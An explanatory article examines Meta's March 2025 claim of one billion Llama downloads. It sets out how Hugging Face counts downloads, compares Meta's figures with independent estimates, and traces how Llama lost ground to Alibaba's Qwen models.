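# Meta's announcement of one billion Llama downloads (March 2025)

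## What Meta announced and what was being downloaded

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the models between February 2023 and April 2025 and let other people download and run them. On Tuesday 18 March 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Threads, a Meta social network, that Llama had reached one billion downloads. BusinessGhana described the message as brief in *Mark Zuckerberg says that Meta’s Llama models have hit 1B downloads*. The total was more than 50% higher than the 650 million Meta had given in early December.

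A longer article, Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama*, accompanied the post. Most of it describes three users. Spotify had used Llama to write short explanations of why a listener might like a recommended song or podcast, and to enrich the commentary of its AI DJs. Fynopsis, an American startup that helps smaller businesses with mergers and acquisitions, used Llama 3.2 to analyse documents and fill in government forms. The developer Srimoyee Mukhopadhyay and two partners had won a programming contest in Austin, Texas, with an app that identifies murals, sculptures and landmarks from a photograph and explains their history.

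In the article, Meta did not define "download", name the websites whose downloads it had added up, or break the total down by model, country or year. The three examples do not show how downloads were counted, since Spotify's product would look the same whether the company had downloaded Llama once or many thousands of times.

### What a person gets

A language model consists of a fairly short piece of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the model, compares the words it predicts with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights contain everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever its licence and whether or not the developer discloses the training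 data.

Model names usually give the number of weights. The smallest Llama has 1.23 billion weights and took about 370,000 hours of processor time to train, according to Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* page. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the download is roughly 2.5 gigabytes, which a phone can store. The largest Llama of the period has 405 billion weights and needs about 810 gigabytes in the same format, so users have to split it across several specialised chips.

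That page is on the Hugging Face Hub, the main public website for downloading open-weight models. A visitor logs in, agrees to share contact information, accepts Meta's licence and downloads the files. A few lines of code then load the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model unless users send them to Meta or publish them.

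A chatbot's model, by contrast, runs on the company's servers, which receive the user's question and send back only the answer. The company can log the exchange, change the model overnight or close the account. Developers who build on such a model usually reach it through an API, which lets their own software send requests to those servers. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) makes the same distinction between releasing a model's trained parameters, which anyone can inspect and modify, and offering access only through a company's products or API.

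People could download Llama or use it through a hosting service. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others ran it on their own computers for paying customers, who did not need to download anything. Meta tracked this hosted use by token volume, the amount of text a model processes, counted in words and pieces of words. In April 2025, Meta also began a limited preview of its own Llama API.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change it in two ways that matter for the download figures. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) reports that a Spotify engineer at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference in April 2025, said a fine-tuned Llama kept the company's costs and delays down. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter, but may reduce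 its quality. Either change produces a derivative, a model made from another model, which its maker can upload for others to download.

Derivatives can themselves have derivatives. Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) describes how the online-shop platform Shopify used fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, a model for images and text that other developers had built on Llama. Shopify was running LLaVA 40 to 60 million times a day, and none of those runs required a new download.

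People who use Meta AI, the company's chatbot inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, do not count toward the billion downloads. The chatbot ran on Llama, but its users download no weights. The download and user counts are easy to confuse because they were close in size. Thurrott's *Meta Announces 1 Billion Downloads for its Open-Source Llama AI Models* put the chatbot's monthly users at 700 million in January 2025, and Engadget reported that by late April Zuckerberg was putting the number at "almost a billion".

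### The models on offer

By the day of the announcement Meta had released six versions of Llama, most of them in several sizes.

| Version | Release | Sizes, in billions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 |

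The first version was for research only, and Meta gave out the weights case by case. Llama 2 was the first to allow commercial use, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. The 11- and 90-billion-parameter models of Llama 3.2 could take in images as well as text, while the two small ones handled only text and were meant for phones and similar devices. Meta wrote in *The future of AI* (2024) that Llama 3.3 performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model at a fraction of the running cost. Developers liked the small models best, according to Engadget's coverage of a conversation at LlamaCon between Zuckerberg and Ali Ghodsi, the head of the data company Databricks.

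Meta released two Llama 4 models, the last Llama models, on 5 April 2025, too late to count toward the billion downloads. Llama later lost its lead among open-weight models, and Meta's newer releases belong to a family called Muse.

### The licence, and the quarrel over "open source"

Meta called Llama "open source" throughout the announcement. Each version came with its own licence, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is typical of those in force in March 2025. It gives the user a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise, and to own the modifications. These rights cover almost everything that most companies and nearly all individuals could want.

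The Llama licence sets several conditions. Anyone who passes on Llama or a product containing it must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its output to train another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibited training other models on the output. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. A user who breaks any of the terms may also lose it, and would then have to delete the model.

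Two restrictions go further. Under the first, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a version's release needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Only that month's users count, so a startup that passed the threshold later would keep its rights to that version. When Llama 2 came out, Fortune (2023) interpreted the clause as a way to lock out rivals such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

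The other is an acceptable use policy, which prohibits obvious crimes, military uses, operating critical infrastructure, and removing safety measures that Meta built into the model. According to Meta's FAQ, for example, an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's power grid. From Llama 3.2 onwards, the policy also denies people and companies based in the European Union a licence for models that handle images, although they may still use products that others build with those models.

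These restrictions are why the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects Meta's use of the term. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, as the 700 million clause does, or against fields of endeavour, as the power-grid rule does. When Llama 2 appeared, the organisation wrote in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the complaint about the Llama 3 versions in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

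"Open-weight" is a more accurate term for Llama than "open source". The Open Source Initiative's argument applies the old definition for software, and on the text of the licence it seems plainly right. The meaning of "open source" was arguably unsettled for language models, where the training data matter as much as the code, but the Initiative's argument does not depend on the data. Meta kept the data largely to itself, and for Llama 3 it disclosed little beyond the claim that they came from a variety of public sources, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Initiative does overstate the exclusion of Europeans, which it describes as covering the model as a whole when the policy covers only the models that handle images. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its publicity, and answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it uses a "bespoke commercial license".

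### Four figures, four wordings

The billion was the third in a series of totals that Meta published within eight months. The wording changed each time.

| Date | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | Meta, company blog | "approaching 350 million downloads on Hugging Face to date" |
| 19 December 2024 | Meta, company blog | "more than 650 million downloads of Llama and its derivatives" |
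| 18 March 2025 | Meta, newsroom article | "downloaded more than one billion times" |
| 29 April 2025 | LlamaCon; Meta, company website | "1.2B+ downloads of Llama" |

Meta gave the 1.2 billion figure at the conference, according to Mezha's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion* (2025), which relied on the technology site TechCrunch. In its written summary of the day, *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), Meta wrote only that it had "surpassed one billion downloads". The larger number does appear on Meta's website, where it was still posted in October 2026.

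Meta's August 2024 figure covered downloads from one website and left out those from its partners' services, which Meta said people were also using. Its December figure included derivatives, of which Meta counted more than 85,000 on Hugging Face alone, but Meta did not say which websites the figure covered. In March 2025 Meta mentioned neither websites nor derivatives, so readers of the article cannot tell whether the billion includes downloads from partners' services or downloads of fine-tuned versions uploaded by third parties. Even on Hugging Face, the download count measures requests for certain files, not the number of people downloading.

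If Meta's totals all count the same thing, downloads accelerated steeply. Meta said in December that downloads had averaged a million a day since the first release. Getting from 650 million in early December to a billion on 18 March would take about 3.4 million a day, and adding another 200 million by the end of April would take nearly five million a day.

Meta also tracks licence approvals, which might have come closer than downloads to a count of people or organisations. Everyone who gets the weights from Meta's own pages has to accept the licence first. In December Meta reported that approvals had more than doubled in six months, but it did not give the total.

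### Why Meta gave the models away

Llama was expensive to make, and investors wondered what Meta would get for the money. The company expected capital spending of up to $40 billion in 2024, much of it related to AI, while Goldman Sachs, AT&T and thousands of other firms could use the models for free. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at UC Berkeley's business school, told Fortune (2024) that the benefit to Meta was "the big puzzle" and hard to justify on purely economic grounds.

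Meta could give Llama away partly because it makes most of its money from advertising and had few model sales to lose, whereas OpenAI would lose sales if it gave away its best model. Meta also needed good models for its Meta AI assistant and the tools that write advertisements, and it reported in December 2024 that outside developers' work had informed its decisions about later models and features. Nolan credits Llama with giving Meta influence in the wider AI industry even as rivals earned more from selling access. Social Media Today made a similar point on the day of the announcement, saying that projects built on Llama may bring Meta no direct income but make its technology the basis of many other products.

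On 19 March 2025, the day after the announcement, a newly unredacted filing in the copyright lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that Meta received a share of the revenue of companies that hosted its Llama models (The Daily Star, *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*). The filing did not identify the hosts that paid.

Meta had reason to publicise how widely people used its models. Developers prefer a model that others already support with tools and advice, and Meta ended the March article by inviting readers to join "the next billion". Investors could not judge Llama by its sales. Downloads were probably the most convenient figure Meta had, since it could not observe what people did with the weights after downloading them.

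## How a download is counted and what the billion contains

Meta has given a separate download figure for only one website, the Hugging Face Hub. Hugging Face publishes its counting rule, and independent estimates of Llama's downloads all start from its records.

### Hugging Face's rule

A model on the Hub is a folder of files, called a repository. The weights of a large model usually fill several files, and some repositories hold the same weights in more than one format. If Hugging Face counted every file it sent, one person fetching one large model could add dozens of downloads. It therefore counts only requests for certain files, which it calls query files. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* gives the rule as it stood in October 2024:

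1. A person or a program asks the server for a file in a repository.
2. The server checks whether that file is a query file. By default the query file is config.json, a small text file that describes how the model is built, or one of three similar files. Some software libraries set a different rule for their own models.
3. If the file is a query file, the server adds one to the model's count. A GET request, which fetches the file, and a HEAD request, which fetches only details such as its size, both count.

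Software that already has a copy of a model often sends a HEAD request to check whether the copy is current. Hugging Face counts this request as a download even though no weights are transferred.

GGUF files, the usual format for running models on personal computers, are an exception. Each file normally contains a whole model at one level of quantization, and a repository may offer a dozen levels. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file downloaded, so someone who copies a repository with twelve of them adds twelve downloads, although most people take only one.

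The public figures include repeat downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a guide for organisations that upload models, states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly, treating everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Hub documentation*. The rule for models was probably the same when Meta made its announcement, since a participant in a June 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, described it in the same terms.

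The download count can differ greatly from actual use. Suppose a software company runs 50 automated tests of its product a day, and each test requests a Llama model's config.json once. The tests add 1,500 downloads in 30 days, even if nobody reads any of the model's output. If a bank downloads the same model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers, it adds only one download.

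### What pushes the count up or down

Automated tests of this kind are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face's internal download records, gives the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, load OPT-125M in their automated tests, so its download count keeps rising although hardly anyone uses it for anything else. The study found that such tests gave models from before 2023 a disproportionate share of the raw count.

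The most downloaded model on the Hub is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a very small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report by Hugging Face, puts its downloads at 1.55 billion in seven months of 2026. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* gives 255.4 million in a snapshot from 9 July 2026, which fits that total if the snapshot covers a month. At that pace, the model gains as many downloads in less than five months as Meta reported for Llama after two years. Many products use the model, but 1.55 billion downloads does not mean that 1.55 billion people installed it.

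Some ways of running a model in production also inflate the count. In the forum thread *Download count for a model deployed as a serverless endpoint*, a developer asked why a niche model had about 1,600 downloads in a month. The developer had put it on a cloud service that shuts down when idle, and another participant explained that the service downloaded the model from the Hub again each time it restarted. People can also download a model many times to make it look popular.

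Other practices lower the count. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report*, a study of open language model adoption, that a company may download a model to its own machines and never return to the Hub. Cloud services may serve all their customers from one stored copy. Hugging Face's counters also miss downloads from other websites and downloads that bypass the query file. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that fetching a model by direct link or through Hugging Face's own software did not raise its count, while requests for an unrelated dummy config.yaml did.

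Even the all-time download counts are unstable. In June 2026, a developer who recorded them daily saw the counts for three popular models fall by between 3.6% and 10.4% in five days. One, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million. Hugging Face replied that it knew about the issue and was working on it.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face argues in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?* that there is no single true count, because the result depends on how one treats HEAD requests, stored copies, spam, and virtual machines whose internet addresses keep changing. Jernite advises researchers to treat the counts as a "noisy variable" and to allow for that noise when they present findings, which Meta did not do in its announcement.

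### The jump in Meta's own figures

Meta reported more than 20 million downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 29 August 2024, or about 650,000 a day. Its published total then rose from nearly 350 million to 650 million by early December. That increase of 300 million in about 100 days averages 3 million a day, between four and five times the August rate.

Two changes that autumn might explain the jump. The December figure explicitly included derivatives, and Meta had released the small Llama 3.2 models in September. According to Lambert and Brand, a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. The smaller model is cheaper to run, and developers load it more often in automated tests.

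The small models explain little of the jump, at least in their original form. Lambert and Brand list lifetime downloads, as of 23 May 2026, for the ten most downloaded models in each size class. The lists include four Llama 3.2 models, which together had about 181 million downloads after 20 months. Even if all of these had come before December 2024, they would account for only 60% of the rise. At an even pace, the four models would have had about 20 million downloads by then.

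Derivatives seem a more likely explanation for the jump. By Meta's count, Hugging Face already hosted more than 60,000 of them in August, and people had been downloading them all along. If Meta added all those past downloads to its total at once, the total would jump even if people weren't downloading Llama any faster.

The August total, though, seems too large to have covered only Meta's own repositories. Lambert and Brand's lists include eleven Llama models released by August 2024. By May 2026 those eleven had about 344 million lifetime downloads, slightly fewer than Meta had reported for Hugging Face 21 months earlier. More than half of the 344 million belong to Llama 3.1, which was five weeks old when Meta published its figure. The lists omit some Llama models, but each had fewer downloads than the tenth model in its class, so they probably do not make up the difference. Either Meta was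 already counting derivatives in August, or it was using data that differ from today's public counters.

Meta's two August figures also seem inconsistent. The company said that total downloads had grown more than tenfold in about a year, which implies at least 315 million downloads over that year, or about 26 million a month. Yet it reported "more than 20 million" for the latest month, just after Llama 3.1 launched. Downloads may have slowed, but it is at least as likely that the monthly figure was a narrower count than the total. In that case, 0.65 million a day is the wrong baseline, and part of the apparent acceleration comes from comparing two different kinds of count.

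A wider count is therefore a better explanation than Llama 3.2, but it is not clear when Meta widened it.

### Three independent counts

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to non-public records. They counted at most one download per user per day. Under that rule, if Hugging Face recognises the hypothetical test that runs 50 times a day as one user, the test adds 30 downloads in 30 days instead of 1,500. The bank still adds one download. The researchers excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads and could include only models that were still public when they collected the data.

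This left 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators and speech recognisers, with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues also give a figure of 1.7 billion unique downloads for the whole Hub, but do not reconcile the two. Meta's billion would be nearly half of the larger total, so it cannot plausibly have been counted on the same basis. Google comes first in the paper's all-time ranking of developers with just 6.5% of downloads, though this ranking counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

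Another of their results gives a rough estimate for Llama itself. Users have to accept conditions before they can download the original Llama models, and all models with such conditions together made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. That share of the full 2.2 billion would be about 80 million. The percentage comes from a sample of the most downloaded models in a single year, so the estimate could be well off, but the true figure would have to be more than ten times higher to reach a billion.

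Lambert and Brand come closer to Meta's subject because they track only language models, about 1,500 of them, all released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face gave them historical data for the leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025, and after that they recorded the public counters every day. They did not remove repeat downloads by the same user. They did remove days from the historical data when a model's downloads were far outside its normal range, because that data contained large swings they could not explain.

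By the end of February 2025, less than three weeks before the announcement, they had counted 177 million downloads for all American developers, including Meta, and 339 million for all countries. At the 3 million a day implied by Meta's figures, Llama alone would have passed the American total in two months. Their count for Llama reached 323.7 million at the end of August 2025 and 476 million six months later.

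Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, found a much higher number: more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. They used Longpre and colleagues' public dashboard, which includes repeat downloads, and stopped counting each model a year after its release. For these two versions, the count covers roughly the first nine months of 2025 and averages a little under 2 million downloads a day.

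| Count | What it covers | Repeat downloads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August 2024 | Llama on Hugging Face | not stated | nearly 350 million |
| Meta, March 2025 | Llama, websites not stated | not stated | more than 1 billion |
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 models of all kinds, June 2020 to August 2025 | one per user per day | 2.2 billion |
| Lambert and Brand | language models from all US developers, November 2023 to February 2025 | included, but unusual spikes removed | 177 million |
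| Lambert and Brand | Llama, November 2023 to August 2025 | included, but unusual spikes removed until July 2025 | 323.7 million |
| Praas and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025, up to a year after release | included | more than 500 million |

The figure from Praas and colleagues shows that a simple reading of public data can produce numbers about as large as Meta's. But their figure is hard to reconcile with *The ATOM Report*, which lists about 380 million all-time downloads for the leading Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Praas and colleagues may have included derivatives, though they do not say so.

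### What could close the gap

Changes in Meta's wording cannot fully explain the gap, because the August 2024 figure covered only Hugging Face and was already about twice what Lambert and Brand found for all American developers half a year later.

Their data miss the first months of Llama 2. But if Meta's total grew more than tenfold in the year to August 2024, it was below 35 million in August 2023, two months before their data begin. Even allowing for some growth in those two months, early downloads account for only a small part of the gap of more than 800 million.

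Lambert and Brand may have filtered out about a billion downloads across the models they track, but Llama does not seem to have lost anything like that many. They write that the tracked models had over 3 billion downloads by March 2026, while their cumulative series reaches only 2.04 billion. If the removal of unusual spikes explains the difference, the removed downloads all date from before July 2025. The sixteen Llama models on their lists had about 537 million lifetime downloads in May 2026, apparently with no filter applied. That is barely more than half of Meta's figure, 14 months after the announcement. Llama models missing from the lists would raise the total somewhat. Unless Hugging Face has since cut its counters heavily, the original Llama models on the Hub had not reached a billion downloads when Meta made its announcement.

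Downloads from Meta's own pages and its partners' services must account for some of the rest. Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar discrepancy in 2026. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba's total was about a third larger than Hugging Face's count, and that Alibaba runs its own download site. Meta's billion is several times the independent counts for Llama, so downloads from other sites could explain the gap alone only if they far outnumbered those from Hugging Face.

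Derivatives are probably the largest missing part. Lambert and Brand track original models and leave out most of the versions other people made from them, which are very popular. Longpre and colleagues found that one four-bit conversion of the smallest Llama 3.2 model was among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, even when counting only one download per user per day. The effect should be even stronger on the public counters because of how Hugging Face counts GGUF files.

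Including such downloads in a total for Llama is a matter of choice. A person who runs a compressed copy of Llama is still using Meta's model. The case for counting a download is weaker when further training has changed the model so much that it no longer behaves like the original. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a download to whoever uploaded the derivative and sometimes to the maker of the original, and they regard both methods as valid. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that the second method starts with the downloaded model and follows the parent listed by each uploader until it reaches a model with no listed parent. Meta has not said whether it used a similar method or how it treated derivatives that list several parents.

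Only Meta can settle how much each source contributed. It would have to break down the total by website, separate its own repositories from other people's, and say whether repeat requests count. By July 2026 Hugging Face was offering large customers a log of every request for the models they publish, with a scrambled identifier for each user and a label distinguishing HEAD requests from GET requests. Meta could use such a log to count the different accounts that had downloaded Llama from its own repositories, but the log wouldn't cover derivatives that others publish.

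## What the figure showed about the spread of open-weight models

A download count is easier to inflate than other signs of developers' interest in a model, such as publishing derivatives of it, paying a hosting service to run it, or still choosing it after rivals release something better. By these measures, Llama was very popular when Meta announced one billion downloads, but much of that interest was already shifting to other models.

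### Derivatives

Meta's count of Llama derivatives on Hugging Face grew by roughly 220 a day between August and December 2024. This is good evidence that many developers were working with Llama and not just trying it out. Publishing a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a model, and automated software tests don't publish derivatives.

The number of derivative models is weaker evidence that anyone used them. By August 2026, 85.6% of models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire. Some people also upload derivatives in bulk. Lambert and Brand attribute a sudden jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam, even though they had excluded models with five downloads or fewer.

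Derivative counts also depend on which models qualify. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Its summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gave 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times the number for the Llama repositories. That implies about 32,000 for Llama, well under half the number Meta had reported 20 months earlier.

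| Date | Who counted | Family | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Meta | Llama | more than 60,000 |
| December 2024 | Meta | Llama | more than 85,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen | more than 113,000 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face | Llama | about 32,000 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen | more than 300,000 |

Developers may have deleted some Llama derivatives, but probably not most of them. More likely, Meta and Hugging Face define Llama derivatives differently. Hugging Face lists Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Hugging Face therefore seems to credit each derivative to its immediate parent, so a model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of Llama counts for Unsloth. Meta may have credited such models to Llama.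 Alibaba's total for Qwen, which Rai reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), is also about twice Hugging Face's.

### The groups that repackage models

Unsloth is one of the companies and volunteers that convert developers' models and redistribute them to the people who run them. A volunteer quantizes a newly released model to several sizes and uploads the results. A laptop user then picks the version that fits in the laptop's memory, often through an app that lists these conversions, and may never visit the original developer's page.

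Longpre and colleagues found that three of these groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, counting only models created in that period. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek's and Qwen's own accounts combined. Meta was not among the top ten. The ranking understates how far Llama had spread, because it counts downloads by uploader and excludes Llama 3.1, which was created just before the period began. Some of the 22% were not downloads of language models, since comfy's most popular files are for generating images and video.

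Developers do little of this work themselves. According to The AI Wire, the Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in August 2026, of which Qwen had published 54. Longpre and colleagues compare the repackagers to cloud providers, because they turn a new model into something ordinary users can run. They also influence which models those users get, since most people with personal computers can't run a model that nobody has converted. The billion downloads therefore reflected other people's work as well as Meta's, especially if Meta included downloads of derivatives.

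### How much people used the models

Token volume measures use more directly than downloads do, because a hosted model processes text only when someone sends it a request. Meta reported that Llama's token volume at its cloud partners was growing but gave no absolute amounts, so its statements do not show how large Llama's hosted use was.

OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, and it publishes data on token volume. Lambert and Brand used this data to calculate each company's share of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Llama's share peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, two months before Meta's announcement, and was zero by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models accounted for up to 75.6% in June.

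OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open-weight models each month, so Llama's recorded share fell to zero once none of its models made the list, even if people still used them. A family whose users are spread over many versions, as Llama's were, is more likely to drop off the list than one with a single popular model.

OpenRouter's customers may not be typical either. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because its selection of models and user base are limited, and because its figures overrepresent models that developers cannot get through an API elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered Llama, so many businesses that used it did not need OpenRouter. The sample may well understate Llama's use at any one time. But all three companies also offered Llama in January 2025, when it had more than a third of the tokens, so this bias doesn't explain such a steep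 fall within seven months.

Llama's total downloads kept rising after its models left OpenRouter's top ten. Lambert and Brand counted another 152 million between September 2025 and the end of February 2026, about 25 million a month. Some of these must have come from people running Llama on their own machines, and others from automated tests and older products that nobody had switched to a newer model. The count does not separate them, so it is a poor measure of how many people were still using Llama.

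Lambert and Brand argue that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. The two measures match well when models are grouped by country. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. The match is weaker for individual developers. DeepSeek dominated OpenRouter for part of 2025 but had only 128 million cumulative downloads by January 2026. In that month Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had 27.2% of the tokens with a model released in December, but it hardly appeared in the download figures.

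All these shares exclude closed models, which companies offer only through their own products and APIs. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If those figures are right, closed models earned nearly five times as much as open-weight models for the same amount of use. Revenue understates the spread of open-weight models because their users pay little or nothing for the model itself. Usage is a better measure, although any estimate of it is likely to miss models that people run privately.

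凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report, describes a different pattern among researchers. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one. Researchers often need to inspect or change a model's weights, while most customers just want a good answer. A large download total is consistent with both findings, because open-weight models can be standard tools for developers and researchers while most people use something else.

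### How Llama lost its lead

According to Lambert and Brand, Llama's lead in downloads was largest in the first quarter of 2025, when Meta made its announcement. Llama's share of new derivatives had already peaked at 44% in August 2024, and it fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% over roughly the same period.

New derivatives probably reflect changes in developers' preferences sooner than downloads do, because developers starting a project can choose any model, while finished products keep downloading the one they already use. Cumulative downloads change even more slowly because they count every download since a model's release. Qwen passed Llama on that measure only in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

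These numbers show that Llama's half-yearly downloads plateaued. All American developers together had 177 million downloads at the start of March 2025, so Llama must have gained at least 147 million in the following six months. It gained 152 million in the next six, while Qwen gained more than 600 million. Praas and colleagues also found Qwen ahead of Llama in 2025, with more than 750 million downloads for the Qwen 2.5 models.

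Quality was one cause. In December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 ranked above every American open-weight model on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January and later replaced Llama as the most liked model on Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choosing among free models tend to take the best. That fits OpenRouter, where switching models is easy, but it doesn't explain why Llama lost its lead in downloads, since DeepSeek never had nearly as many. Other Chinese newcomers mattered even less in 2025. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes adoption of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited.

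Llama 4 gave developers little reason to return to Llama. Meta released it in April 2025, the same month as Qwen 3. According to Lambert and Brand, Llama's downloads plateaued and its use on hosting services collapsed after that release. Their May 2026 lists of the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes include three versions of Llama 2, from 2023, but no Llama 4 model. Llama 4's poor reception probably helps explain why the decline continued, but it can't have started the decline, because Llama had been losing derivatives to Qwen 2.5 since September 2024.

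Qwen's small models probably did most to change the download ranking. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen has 44% of that segment. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Qwen also offers popular models about half the size of the smallest Llama. Automated tests tend to use small models, so Qwen's lead in downloads may exaggerate its lead in use, a problem that does not affect its lead in derivatives.

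Alibaba also imposed fewer conditions. Willison notes in *Qwen 3 offers a case study* that all eight Qwen 3 models came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no equivalent of Meta's 700-million-user clause or its naming rule. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's reasons for Qwen's popularity as a base model include this licence, frequent releases and a full range of sizes. The licence was probably the least important of the three. Meta's terms were already stricter in 2024, when Llama led in derivatives, and few developers have enough users for Meta's limit to affect them.

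Frequent releases matter because interest in an open-weight model fades quickly. Hugging Face's spring report puts the average period of engagement at about six weeks. Interest in Llama lasted longer. Meta released few open-weight models in the year to March 2026, yet Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives, roughly level with Google's Gemma and behind only Qwen.

### Three billion downloads for Qwen

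In August 2026 Alibaba made a similar announcement, saying in an emailed statement that its models had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai reported this as the total for the past six months. Hugging Face's summer report counted 227 million downloads of Meta's models for 2026. Alibaba's figure comes from the company itself and Meta's from a single website, so dividing one by the other would greatly overstate Alibaba's lead.

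Hugging Face's own count allows a fairer comparison. It recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Qwen had nine times as many downloads as Meta, and at that rate would reach a billion in about three and a half months.

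The period Alibaba's total covers is also in doubt. Both eWeek and CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) call the 3 billion cumulative and say it covers all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. Their reading seems more likely than Rai's. Lambert and Brand's data imply that Qwen had between 630 and 700 million downloads on Hugging Face before 2026. Adding the 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion, which leaves only about 300 million for other sites. If Alibaba had reached 3 billion in six months, around a billion or more downloads would have had to come from outside Hugging Face.

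Hugging Face's figures are useful because it counts every model family by the same rule, and a ninefold gap is too large for ordinary counting noise to explain. The download figures also agree with the counts of derivative models. The spring report found that Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined, and that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads. None of these figures is a count of people, and The AI Wire repeats Hugging Face's warning that activity on the Hub does not measure API use, private deployments or market share.

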